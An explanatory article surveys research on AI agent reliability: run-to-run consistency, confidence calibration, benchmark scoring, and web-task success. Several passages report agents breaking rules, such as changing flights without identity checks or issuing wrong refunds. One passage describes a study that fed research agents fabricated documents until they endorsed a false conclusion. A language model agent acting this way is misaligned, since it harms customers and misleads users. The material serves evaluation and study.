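Occasional failures lower the score sharply. An agent that succeeds on 90% of its runs scores 0.64, and one that succeeds on 80% scores (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36, which is closer to the score for a coin toss (0) than for perfect consistency (1).

An earlier preprint of the study used the wrong formula for consistency. The formula used an estimate of variance meant for inferring a whole population from a small sample, which made the variance slightly too large. The score for any task with mixed results then came out below zero, and the software rounded it up to zero. As a result, an agent that succeeded four times out of five scored the same as one that succeeded three times. Figures from the preprint therefore make agents look less consistent than they were.

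With the corrected formula, outcome consistency across both tests ranged from 0.55 to 0.87. The averages can also be used to estimate how often an agent's results varied. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA lists a success rate of 79.2% and an outcome consistency of 0.84 for the most accurate agent. With five runs, a question with mixed results can score only 0.36 or 0.04. If every question counts equally, this agent must have been right on some runs and wrong on others for roughly a sixth to a quarter of the questions, and right all five times for between about 59% and 74%.

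A high consistency score does not by itself make an agent good. The least accurate agent on GAIA answered only 12.9% of the questions correctly, but it scored 0.84 for outcome consistency because it mostly failed the same questions each time.

The same agent can give different results for the same request because language models usually choose their words with some randomness. A setting called temperature controls how much. The researchers set it to zero where they could, but reasoning models don't offer the setting. Even at zero, tiny rounding differences remain, which can depend on what else the company's servers are processing. If an agent produces one different word early in its reasoning, every step that follows can change.

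Consumer products may well run at higher temperatures, so the study could overstate how consistent they are. The company that hosts the model may also make a difference. OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench* compares both models and providers on the same airline tasks, taken from a successor to τ-bench, with the same grading.

Agents were more consistent in which actions they took than in the order they took them. Across both tests, consistency scores ranged from 0.77 to 0.90 for the mix of actions and from 0.58 to 0.78 for their order. Often the order makes no difference, as when an agent reads the menu before the reviews. It matters a great deal when the actions include asking for approval and clicking "Complete booking".

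### Rewordings and broken tools

The team had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, reword each request the way people type, with abbreviations, typos and missing capitals. The sushi request, for example, might become "need sushi table vancouver fri 6pm, 4 ppl pls". Prompt robustness is the success rate on the rewordings divided by the success rate on the originals, capped at 1.

On GAIA, these scores ranged from 0.66 to 1.00. The agent with the highest overall reliability score got only 0.77 on this measure. It answered 68.5% of the original questions correctly, so its success rate on the reworded ones would have been about 53%. Some of the drop may come from errors in GPT-4o's rewording, because any detail it left out would count against the agent.

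For most of the leading models, rewording requests hurt performance less on τ-bench than on GAIA. An airline agent has a fixed set of tools, so a slightly different reading of the request usually leads to the same few actions. On the open web, the same change can lead to a different search and then to different pages. Most consumer requests are closer to GAIA's open-web tasks.

Technical faults caused surprisingly little trouble. The researchers triggered faults such as timeouts and server errors in 20% of tool calls, and 12 of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their normal success rate. This suggests that agents usually recover from errors that produce a message. But the test was fairly gentle. In the published procedure, software around the agent retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. All three retries fail about one time in ten, so only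 about 2% of all calls would fail for good. An agent that copes with this might still do badly when a restaurant's booking site is down all evening.

Changes in format, such as a new date style or a renamed field, also did little harm, with scores between 0.82 and 1.00. The researchers acknowledge that real websites change in more ways than they tested.

### How far to trust an agent's confidence

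An unreliable agent would be easier to work with if it warned users before it failed. In one study, the agent reviewed its history after each task and rated its confidence in the result from 0 to 100. More elaborate methods involve examining the model's internals or training a second model to predict failures, but people who use commercial models through ordinary interfaces generally can't use them.

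Calibration is how closely an agent's stated confidence matches its actual success rate. If an agent assigns 80% confidence to each of a hundred bookings and 80 are right, it is well calibrated at that level. But an agent that assigns 80% every time can be perfectly calibrated even though its scores can't be used to identify the 20 wrong bookings.

Discrimination measures that second ability as the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination. It starts from the average of (confidence − result)², where the result is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The agent that always says 80% has an average squared error of 0.16. One that says 95% for every success and 20% for every failure has an average squared error of 0.01.

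Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models. On GAIA, calibration scores ranged from 0.38 to 0.97. Discrimination scores on the same questions ranged from 0.57 to 0.80, with little sign of progress and some decline among the newest models. The most accurate agent had the lowest discrimination score, 0.57, which means its confidence was almost no help in identifying its wrong answers.

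On τ-bench, agents have generally become better at giving their correct results higher confidence than their incorrect ones, but they started from a low level. For most models, acting only on the results they were most confident about still worked no better than picking at random. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. All the agents were badly overconfident on these tasks, although newer Claude models were slightly less so. On GAIA, Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident.

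This limits an otherwise attractive design in which an agent completes a booking when it is confident and asks the user when it isn't. With good calibration, the company could estimate roughly how many bookings will go wrong across all its users, but deciding which users to ask requires good discrimination.

### When agents break the rules

An agent can reach the right result in an unacceptable way. Suppose a caller gives an airline's AI agent a booking reference, and the agent changes the flight without checking the caller's identity. If the caller is the passenger, the database ends up correct and the task counts as a success. But an agent that skips this check could also change a flight for someone who guessed the reference.

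To find such cases, the researchers had GPT-4o check whole trajectories for broken rules. On τ-bench, the rules covered identity checks, unauthorised changes, incorrect amounts of money and giving in to customers who pressed for an exception. Averaged over both tests, the worst agent committed no violations in 67% of attempts, and the best in 99%. The newest leading models broke far fewer rules than older ones. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation.

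The severity scores are less reassuring, because violations by ten of the 15 agents averaged medium severity or worse across the two tests. The researchers gave each violation a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1 for low, medium or high severity and subtracted the average from 1, so these ten agents scored 0.50 or less. The best agents' averages are based on very few violations.

All of the safety scores rely on GPT-4o to identify violations. It may have missed some or flagged harmless actions, and the researchers list human review as future work. The fall in violations is probably real, since it is large and appears across companies, but the exact percentages are less certain.

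### Two years of progress

Across τ-bench and GAIA, the 15 agents' success rates ranged from 16.7% to 80.0%, while their overall reliability scores ranged only from 0.69 to 0.87. Princeton researchers conclude that 24 months of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small improvements in reliability. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than the models they replaced but no more reliable.

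This contrast arises partly because the score separates consistency and robustness from accuracy by design, so an agent that nearly always fails can still score well on consistency. Robustness was also already close to its maximum for many older models and had little room to rise. Users of newer models see far fewer failures than before, despite the flat reliability score. But the remaining failures are still hard to foresee, and it is still uncertain whether an agent will repeat a success.

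The tracker's newest models date from April and May 2026. ShellBench, which the OpenClaw Foundation launched on 24 November 2026 with Hugging Face, the University of California, Berkeley, and other partners, covers a later generation. It has 100 everyday tasks, such as reconciling expenses and booking venues, in which the agent gets short requests and has to work with untidy emails, receipts and spreadsheets. *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reported that agents using the leading models failed to complete about four tasks in ten.

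Organisers tested 12 AI models in five scaffolds, for 53,100 runs in all. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, completed 62.5% of tasks (Faisal, 2026, *Even the Best AI Agents Fail Four in Ten Everyday Tasks*). In all, 15.7% of attempts failed at least one safety check, partly because some workspaces contained planted malicious instructions. *ShellBench* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that the test also found problems with consistency.

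Agents with the same 62.5% success rate can differ greatly in consistency. If GPT-6 Astra had a 62.5% chance of success on every attempt at every task, it would complete only about 10% of tasks five times in a row, whereas if it always succeeded on the same tasks and failed on the rest, it would complete 62.5% of them five times in a row.

Newer models are also inconsistent when they only have to answer questions. Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam measures how often a chatbot gets easy questions right every time. Rojas (2026) reported on 4 December, in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, that the leading model, from a competitor, scored 92.4%. The exam tests single answers, not agents, so its score can't be used as p in the compounding formula. It does suggest that some inconsistency is present before an agent takes its first action.

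### Would a capable enough agent be reliable anyway?

One objection is that this measurement will become unnecessary as models improve. An agent that always succeeds is perfectly consistent and can safely claim complete confidence. If models keep improving, developers could concentrate on capability, and reliability would follow.

The Princeton researchers accept this for an agent with perfect accuracy, but point out that agents still fall well short of it on realistic tasks. They also expect people to keep designing harder tests as models improve. Until accuracy is perfect, two agents with the same success rate can fail in different ways. Developers can find the cause when an agent always fails on the same kinds of task, or stop it from attempting them. Both are much harder when the agent fails on different tasks each time.

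The strength of the objection depends on how close an agent's success rate is to 100%. For an average success rate a, pass^5 must lie between a⁵, when the agent has the same chance on every task, and a, when it always succeeds on some tasks and always fails on the rest. That range is 33% to 80% for a success rate of 80%, 77% to 95% for a rate of 95%, and 95% to 99% for a rate of 99%. At 99%, a user who knows the success rate can estimate repeated success closely, but still can't tell how much harm the remaining 1% might do.

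The results so far only partly support the objection. Calibration, robustness and safety generally improve with larger models, and reasoning models are more reliable than others. But smaller models are often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. The researchers suggest that a larger model can find more ways to solve a problem, so its runs differ more. People may also give better agents longer tasks, in which errors can compound over more steps even if each step is more reliable.

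Consistency isn't always desirable. Someone who asks for dinner ideas might prefer a different list each week. The researchers therefore let whoever uses the measures decide which ones matter. For a booking, the agent can take different steps each time, as long as the date and party size stay the same.

They also argue that the standard should rise with the agent's independence. In their view, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be useful to someone who reviews its work, but unacceptable when it acts alone. That seems too strict for errands that are cheap to undo. But the sushi restaurant charges $25 per person for a no-show. If one booking in ten is for the wrong evening and nobody notices, a party of four loses $100 each time, or an average of $10 per booking.

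## How trustworthy are answers built from many searches?

More searching makes an answer more accurate when it finds evidence the agent lacked. Such evidence tends to turn up early or not at all, and each further page the agent reads may introduce false information.

Suppose an agent writes a long report on sushi restaurants for someone with a shellfish allergy. The report might falsely claim that one restaurant has a separate kitchen for shellfish. It might make a true claim but cite a page that doesn't support it, such as one that lists only the opening hours. Or every sentence might be true and properly cited, but the report omits that one restaurant fries prawns in the same oil as everything else.

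Readers can find a bad citation in an AI-generated report by opening the link, but they need another source to find a false claim. Omissions are the hardest errors to notice because there is nothing in the report to check.

### Single-turn answers in 2025

In February 2025, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 articles, ten from each of 20 publishers, and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They used only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in its top three results. The tools still answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, as CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reported that March. Error rates ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3.

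ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the 200 articles it was tested on, expressed doubt 15 times and never declined to answer. Grok 3 gave 154 citations that led to error pages. The researchers ran each query only once, and few people use a search tool to trace a quotation, so these figures are a poor guide to the accuracy of everyday answers.

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, used more ordinary questions. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions about the news to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists graded 2,709 answers. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports that 45% of them had at least one significant problem. Sourcing problems were the most common (31%), followed by problems with accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%).

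Gemini accounts for much of the sourcing figure. Its answers had significant sourcing problems 72% of the time, compared with 24% or less for the other assistants. In one answer about Elon Musk, it treated a satirical Radio France segment as news and linked to a *Telegraph* video that contained none of the information. Apart from sourcing, the assistants did best on simple, stable facts. Journalists found significant problems in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, but in 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake.

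The graders worked for broadcasters whose material the assistants were using, so they were well placed to spot errors but also had a stake in the result. The BBC had run an earlier round of its own. On its questions, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in that round to 37% in the later one.

In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the 2025 figures, which suggests no newer round had appeared. Other organisations have since run different tests. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks in 2026. Many answers were accurate, according to its *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, but some gave outdated figures as current. Several models also presented rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied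 everywhere, which could mislead someone in Scotland about what they are entitled to.

Oumi, an AI startup, tested Google's AI Overviews for the *New York Times* on short factual questions in October 2025 and again in February 2026, after Google had upgraded the underlying model. About 91% of the February answers were right, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. But the linked pages did not fully support 56% of those correct answers, up from 37% in October. On these figures, about 40% of the February answers were both right and fully supported (0.91 × 0.44). Google objected that the study had "serious holes". Language models graded the answers, although Oumi checked a sample by hand to estimate the models' error rates.

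### How researchers test research agents

Researchers mainly use three methods to test deep research agents, and each can miss some of the failures in the sushi report.

| Method | False claim | Unsupported citation | Omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunt for a short answer | Detects it only in the final answer | Misses it | Misses it |
| Scoring against an expert rubric | Detects it if it concerns a point on the rubric | Usually misses it | Detects it if the point is on the rubric |
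| Claim-by-claim citation check | Misses it if the cited page is wrong too | Detects it | Misses it |

BrowseComp is the best-known test of searching for short answers. Each question gives several clues to one obscure answer that is hard to find but easy to mark. In October 2026, Steel.dev's leaderboard listed scores of 91.2% for Kimi K3, an open model from China's Moonshot AI, and 90.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Anthropic let Opus 5 use up to ten million tokens, far more than an ordinary request is likely to be allowed.

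These scores show that agents can be very good at finding a fact that certainly exists. Someone choosing a restaurant or a heat pump is asking a more open question, and may need to be told that the evidence is thin. BrowseComp also gives full marks for a correct answer even if the pages the agent found don't support it.

**Expert rubrics.** Here specialists decide in advance what a good answer must cover. Zhao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval*, had experts divide 739 questions, on subjects from biology to robotics, into an average of 3.7 aspects each. The experts weighted every aspect by its importance. A language model then gives the answer a coverage score c of 0, 0.5 or 1 for each aspect, and adds up the results using the weights w, which sum to 1:

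completeness = Σ wₐcₐ

If the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, an answer that covers all of the most important aspect, covers half of the next and omits the last scores 0.5 + 0.15 + 0 = 0.65, even if every sentence in it is true. The method depends on the experts' list, though, and a general rubric for restaurant reports might well not include frying oil.

**Citation checks.** Software splits a report into claims, opens the page cited for each and has a language model judge whether the page supports the claim. *MMDeepResearch-Bench* (Huang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) combined this check with scores for writing and use of images. It tested 28 systems on 140 tasks, each with images such as charts or screenshots. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, with 50.6 out of 100, just ahead of Google's Gemini Deep Research at 49.4. Perplexity's research agent scored 37.6, and a version of ChatGPT deep research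 built on the older o3-mini model scored 29.5.

How well a report was written was a poor guide to the quality of its evidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 88 for insight but only 12 for how well its citations covered its claims. Gemini Deep Research covered more of its claims with citations than Gemini 3 Pro, the model it runs on, but made more errors about people, organisations and other named things. The overall scores call for some caution because, when comparing two reports, the automatic grader chose the same one as the majority of human judges only 73.5% of the time. The judges agreed with one another slightly less often.

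### Which searches pay off

None of these scores measures whether an agent needed all its searches. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (Liu and Zhu, 2026) examined this step by step, using 830 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. Human annotators had already marked each question's key documents, which contain enough information to work out the answer. Six agents used the same search engine and scaffold, with up to 128 turns per question.

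| Model | Correct answers | Median number of searches | Average share of key documents found |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 38.0% | 33 | 52.0% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 52.2% | 30 | 64.2% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 55.2% | 19 | 63.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 68.6% | 21 | 75.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 69.2% | 22 | 78.2% |
| GLM 5.1 | 74.1% | 14 | 78.7% |

Among six agents, the most accurate searched the least and the least accurate searched the most. Accuracy rose with the share of relevant documents an agent found, not with the amount of text it read. Six agents are too few to prove much, so the researchers also compared agents on the same questions. On the 366 questions where only some agents found a key document, those that found one answered correctly 73.8% of the time, and the others 2.2%.

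Depending on the agent, between 78% and 94% of searches turned up no new evidence. About half of the evidence agents had found by their 25th search came from the first five. Agents searched about two to three times as long on questions they got wrong as on those they got right, and most of that searching came after the last useful result. A long search is often a symptom of failure, not necessarily its cause, because an agent may continue when it hasn't found the answer.

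Later searches still had some value. The researchers estimate that the agents would have kept 86% to 92% of their correct answers if limited to 20 searches, and at least 97% if limited to 40. They assume that an agent forced to stop early would have given the same answer it eventually gave.

More searching also can't fix every error. Five of the six agents made most of their errors when they had found no key document, but Kimi K2.6 made most of its errors after finding one. GPT-4o still got 12.5% of the questions wrong when it was given the relevant documents directly. Some of the agents' apparent errors may be marking mistakes, since up to a fifth of an agent's answers marked wrong closely resembled the right one.

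All six models have open weights, so anyone can download them. None is the model behind Gemini or ChatGPT. Four of the agents showed the same pattern on 200 BrowseComp questions with live web search, so the finding seems to hold beyond the fixed collection. GLM 5.1 answered 64.0% correctly with about 65 tool calls per question, and DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 61.5% correctly with 81.

### How one false page becomes a conclusion

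A relevant page helps only if it is accurate. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how agents respond to false sources. For each of 100 research tasks, they invented a false conclusion and had a language model write documents supporting it, in the style of papers, news articles, blogs or social media posts. They inserted these documents into the agents' search results without publishing them on the web. The documents contained false information but no commands to the agent, which are a separate danger.

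One task concerns Gaussian, a program that chemists use to simulate molecules. A user wants to model a catalyst in an electric field but doesn't know which way the molecule is facing. The false documents describe a new setting, "isotropic_field", that supposedly solves the problem automatically, improves accuracy by at least 17.3% and is already in use by 92% of research groups. No such setting exists. The documents are from the study, but the following trajectory is invented to show how an agent could come to recommend the setting:

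1. The agent searches for ways to set the field and finds a false document that looks like a scientific paper. It writes in its history that the new setting handles unknown directions.
2. It searches for "isotropic_field accuracy benchmark". This query already assumes that the setting exists, so the search engine returns the same document and a blog post that repeats it.
3. It finds no page that contradicts them, since hardly anyone writes about a setting that doesn't exist. It treats the lack of contradiction as support.
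4. To save space, the scaffold shortens the record to "17.3% more accurate, used by 92% of groups". The source is no longer attached.
5. The agent writes a report that recommends the setting. It cites the false paper alongside genuine papers on catalysts and the program's real manual.

The researchers saw part of this pattern in real trajectories, where misleading material from early searches reappeared as the agent wrote its report. A false premise can also come from the agent's reading of the question. Liu and Zhu describe a question about the official bird of an American state. The state was Idaho, and the clues included a border with a region of a neighbouring country. GLM 5.1 took this to mean that the state could be abroad and settled on Uttarakhand in India. It then reinterpreted the remaining clues to fit and, after 38 searches, answered with a Himalayan bird.

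A long list of citations makes the false paper harder for a reader to find. If one of a report's 40 citations leads to it, a reader who checks five at random has a 12.5% chance of opening it. If the report had only ten citations, the chance would be 50%. The genuine links also give the reader good reason to trust the rest. A reader who does open the false paper will see that it supports the claim, and an automatic citation check would pass it for the same reason.

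Most readers won't check the links. Only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to them, according to *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026). Checking random links is also an inefficient way to find this kind of error. It would be better to check the claim the recommendation depends on, here that the setting exists, against the program's manual.

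### How often agents accept the false conclusion

Zhu and colleagues counted a report as a failure only if it endorsed the false conclusion as its own. They tested two open research scaffolds, ByteDance's DeerFlow and WebThinker, each with three models: DeepSeek-V4 Pro, Qwen3.5-397B and Intern-S1-Pro. No report reached the false conclusion when there were no false documents, but an average of 54.7% did when one was available. Adding more made little difference; with five, the average was 58.3%.

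The appearance of the fake documents mattered more than their position in the search results. With up to three documents attributed to prestigious institutions, agents accepted the false conclusion in 61.0% of reports when the documents looked like papers and 37.5% when they looked like social media posts. These rates come from deliberately convincing fakes, so they can't be used to estimate how many ordinary reports contain a false conclusion, which also depends on how often agents find such pages on the open web.

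The models that ran the research agents could recognise the documents as false, but often didn't do so during a long task. Before the experiment, the researchers had five models check each document using web search, and kept only those that all five judged misleading. The five included all three models that later ran the agents.

The researchers told DeerFlow to verify important claims and had a second agent check the finished report. With the two stronger models, these precautions together reduced the failure rate from 65% or less to as little as 15%, but with Intern-S1-Pro it was still 62%. The second agent searched the same contaminated collection, so it could find the false documents again and accept them.

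This study does include a consumer product, Gemini Deep Research, which adopted the false conclusion in 27% of reports when given one document and 54% when given three. However, the researchers couldn't alter Google's search results, so they supplied the documents as local sources and left web search on. An agent may reasonably give more weight to files from its user than to pages it finds itself. When the documents appeared to come from obscure sources, Gemini adopted the conclusion only 8% of the time.

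### What agents do when the evidence gets worse

An agent that can't find good evidence should say so. *DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, 2026) tested whether agents do this by replacing the search engine with a language model that wrote one document for each query. This let the researchers control how often the documents looked trustworthy, addressed the query and contained correct facts. They lowered one of these qualities at a time, from 100% to 50% and then 0%, and collected 33,600 trajectories from 12 systems.

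Across all the systems, the share of correct answers fell from 66% with good documents to 57% at the middle level and 30% at the lowest. Costs nearly doubled, largely because some systems kept searching for something better.

The systems failed in different ways. When every document was irrelevant, Search-R1 answered 79.2% of questions incorrectly, up from 19.5%. Warning signs about sources also barely affected its accuracy, which was about 80% whether documents came from plausible websites or known fake-news domains. The OpenAI models more often declined to answer or used up their 100 searches. Relevant but false documents were especially harmful. DR-Tulu, an open research agent, answered 59.1% of questions incorrectly when the documents were false, compared with 33.8% when they were irrelevant.

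A simple count of correct answers doesn't show this difference, so the researchers devised a score that gives credit for not answering when the evidence is poor. A correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. Declining to answer, or running out of searches, scores 1 − ρ, where ρ is the product of the shares of documents that are trustworthy, relevant and factual. If all the documents are trustworthy and relevant but only half are factual, ρ is 0.5 and declining scores 0.5.

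At the lowest quality level, GPT-5 mini at its highest reasoning setting was right only 27% of the time but scored 0.96. Search-R1 was right more often, at 35%, but scored 0.37 because it rarely declined to answer. GPT-5 mini would be safer for a user about to spend money based on the answer, though it would often be no help.

The 12 systems are quite different from current consumer products. Six are versions of GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini, small OpenAI models from before the GPT-6 generation. The other six are research agents with three to eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), also small by current standards. Real searches return several pages at once, which gives an agent more opportunity to compare them.

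In the experiment, GPT-5 mini at its medium setting answered 60% of HotpotQA questions correctly even when every document was false, probably from memory. On the more obscure BrowseComp-Plus questions, the systems' scores fell almost to zero. An agent may therefore reject a false page about a famous building but accept one about a new restaurant.

### When more searching corrects a mistake

Zhu and colleagues' experiment on timing provides the best evidence that later research can remove an early error. Agents adopted the false documents' conclusion in 40.5% of reports when the documents appeared in the first search, and in 85.5% when they appeared just before the agent wrote its report. The researchers suggest that further research gave the agents a chance to challenge or displace the false material.

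However, a system can drop a false claim without disproving it. WebThinker, which condenses its evidence as it goes, adopted the early false conclusion in 27.7% of reports. DeerFlow, which preserves the documents it finds, did so in 53.3%. WebThinker may have done better partly because the false claim dropped out of its summaries.

Another comparison varies the effort setting while keeping the model the same. The table shows DeepStress results at the middle quality level, averaged over the three kinds of damage.

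| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 64% correct | 76% correct | 73% correct |
| GPT-5 mini | 63% correct | 76% correct | 51% correct |

Moving from low to medium effort added 12 or 13 percentage points. It added 10 points even when all the documents were good, so most of the gain probably didn't come from catching bad ones. At high effort, GPT-5 mini often ran out of searches before it answered. Stronger models can use a higher limit. OpenRouter ran BrowseComp with limits of 1, 5 and 25 turns, and Claude Opus 5 with 25 turns had the best result in August 2026, at 89.0%.

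What the agent searches for also matters. On the Idaho question, Kimi K2.6 made 37 searches, one fewer than GLM 5.1, but it tried a series of American states and tested the clues against each, so it could discard a wrong guess. In the Gaussian example, more searches for "isotropic_field" would mostly have returned pages that repeat the false claim, but a search for the program's official list of settings could have exposed it.

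Comparing sources works best when their errors are independent. In DeepStress, the false documents weren't written to agree with one another, while the true ones drew on the same evidence, so an agent could look for the version that kept recurring. On the real web, false claims often recur too, because websites copy one another. If five restaurant guides have copied the same outdated menu, an agent that reads all five has checked only one independent source.

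## How often do agents complete web tasks, and do they choose well?

Researchers can usually check an AI's answers against an answer key. When an agent books or buys something on a live website, they first have to decide which outcomes count as correct, and then find out what happened.

If one agent tries to book the sushi table on Monday and another tries on Tuesday, the restaurant may have filled up in between, making the second agent's task harder. Another restaurant might suit the user equally well, so the tester can't mark every other booking wrong. An attempt can also look finished when it isn't, because a correctly completed form doesn't book the table until the agent submits it.

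Tests on live websites also go out of date. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) checked 650 tasks from Mind2Web, a collection published in 2023, and found that 47% no longer worked or had outdated reference solutions. *Back to Basics* (2026) moved the dates in 64 hotel and flight tasks forward by three years, because the original tasks were for trips in 2023 and 2024.

### Three ways to judge success

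| Method | What the tester examines | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| End state | The site's records, or the final request the agent sent | A confident but false summary can't fool it | Only the business can see a live site's records, and fixed rules can reject acceptable results |
| Human review | Screenshots and actions, read by people | Reviewers can accept a valid solution nobody expected | Slow and expensive |
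| AI judge | Screenshots and actions, read by a language model | Cheap enough to repeat often | Wrong about one attempt in seven |

τ-bench could use the end state because its designers built the airline's database. Fixed rules can be too strict even on replica sites. Xue and colleagues reproduce results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on WebArena, a set of self-hosted websites. Human reviewers passed 55.1% of its attempts, while the official rules passed only 30.8%.

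For their own test, Xue and colleagues had at least two people review each attempt and a third settle disagreements. They also built an AI judge, WebJudge, which works in three steps:

1. A language model lists the key requirements in the request, such as a restaurant's location and rating.
2. It describes each screenshot, rates its relevance from 1 to 5 and keeps the most relevant ones.
3. It decides whether the attempt succeeded from the requirements, the chosen screenshots and the list of actions.

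The judge never reads the agent's closing message. The OSU NLP Group, the Ohio State University team that maintains the test, tells entrants to leave it out because it can contain invented claims, which lead judges to mark failed attempts as successful.

With o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, WebJudge agreed with the human reviewers on 85.7% of attempts. Its success rates differed from theirs by only 3.8 percentage points on average, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. *StructAgent* (2026) tested a newer judge on 150 attempts. It passed about seven that people had failed and failed about 14 that people had passed, so its 21 or so wrong verdicts changed the success rate by only about seven attempts, or 4.7 points. Such a judge is useful for comparing agents, but would be much less useful for confirming that one person's task, such as booking a table, was completed.

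### How earlier scores came to be inflated

By early 2025, developers were reporting success rates close to 90% on WebVoyager, then the most widely used test on live websites. Xue and colleagues suspected the test was too easy, so they built a simple agent that could only search Google and open one of the results. It solved 51% of a sample of WebVoyager tasks.

WebVoyager also covers only 15 websites, and its automatic judge relied partly on agents' own accounts of their actions. The researchers therefore built Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on 136 popular sites. A person needs five steps or fewer for 83 tasks, six to ten for 143, and at least 11 for the other 74. Each agent starts on a specified site and is told not to use Google Search. The simple search agent solved 22% of a sample of these tasks.

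The team tested six agents, and human reviewers judged every attempt. OpenAI's Operator completed 61.3% of the tasks and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7 completed 56.3%. The other four scored between 28.0% and 30.7%, and the best of those four, SeeAct, dated from early 2024. Browser Use completed 30.0%, although its developers had reported a score near 90% on WebVoyager.

Agents succeeded much less often on longer tasks. Their average success rate fell by 31.6 percentage points from easy to medium tasks and by another 15.4 points from medium to hard ones. Operator took 2.6 times as many steps as a person on the tasks it completed, and up to 44 minutes on difficult ones.

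### Scores in 2026

Agents have since come close to a perfect score on the same test. Yutori's *Computer-use leaderboards* lists Handoff, an agent from the company Hark, as the leader in August 2026 with 97.7%. Yutori sells its own agent, which scored 97.3%, according to Careerflow's *Submit Your Agent for Evaluation*. The two agents failed seven and eight of the 300 tasks, so their order means very little.

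Both results come from human review, which makes them more credible than most company claims. But the tasks are public, so a developer can keep adjusting an agent until it passes them. Careerflow, which runs the reviews, also charges entrants $3,500 for a full set and gives them an error analysis. The OSU NLP Group asks developers not to train on the tasks, but developers could still raise an agent's score by changing its scaffold to suit these 136 sites.

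Results from other sources are hard to compare. Steel.dev lists 97.0% for Browser Use and 93.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and notes that the two companies used different judges. The raw data behind OpenAI's figure isn't public. *Back to Basics* uses only 280 of the tasks, because nine sites blocked the researchers' network.

Academic teams have reported lower scores, some of them with older models. *Avenir-Web* (February 2026) describes an open-source agent that scored 53.7% with Gemini 3 Pro. Princeton's *Online Mind2Web* page reports its own runs with 2025 models, in which the best agent, GPT-5 in the SeeAct scaffold, scored 42.3%. The same model at the same setting scored 32.0% in the other scaffold, Browser-Use.

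Newer tests suggest that a near-perfect score on Online-Mind2Web is weak evidence of how well an agent handles everyday errands. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested purchases, bookings and forms on live sites. *WebRetriever* (2026) contains 1,550 tasks on 800 sites across many industries and languages, and *WebFovea* (2026) lists human-checked results for its hardest version. MyPCBench, which Yutori also tracks, gives the agent a computer with a user's history and logged-in accounts.

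| Test | Date of result | Agent's task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web | August 2026 | Complete a task on one of 136 popular sites | Hark Handoff, 97.7% |
| MyPCBench | July 2026 | Run errands in 17 web applications | Claude Opus 4.8, 62.0% (self-reported) |
| ClawBench | April 2026 | Buy, book or submit a form on a live site | Claude Sonnet 4.6, 33.3% |
| WebRetriever, end to end | October 2026 | Find the right page on one of 800 sites and retrieve what the user needs | Kimi K3, 28% |

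Kimi K3 scored 91.2% on BrowseComp. Finding an obscure fact and working through an unfamiliar website are evidently different skills, at least for this model. In *WebRetriever*'s own runs, agents averaged 21.1% on basic navigation. With a written guide to the site, they averaged 29.2%, and the best agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 45.2%.

Partial credit can also raise a score, even though a partly completed restaurant booking doesn't get the user a table. OpenAI's September launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of long computer tasks. In July, the top score for the same test on Yutori's list was 20.6%. That score belongs to an older model, but it also counts only fully completed tasks, whereas OpenAI's gives credit for partial progress and covers only a subset of tasks that work offline.

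### Booking and buying on live sites

ClawBench's tasks come closest to the errands that Google and OpenAI advertise. The 153 tasks cover 144 sites and include placing orders, making reservations and applying for jobs. The researchers first had a person complete each task and identified the final message that the browser sends to submit it. When an agent tries to send the same message, their software records the contents and blocks it before it reaches the business, so the test doesn't create real orders or applications.

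This solves part of the end-state problem. The researchers can't see the restaurant's records, but they can check exactly what the agent tried to send, including the date and party size. They had to leave out tasks with no safe place to intervene, such as some real payments, and sites that require a code sent to a phone, though an ordinary user would encounter both.

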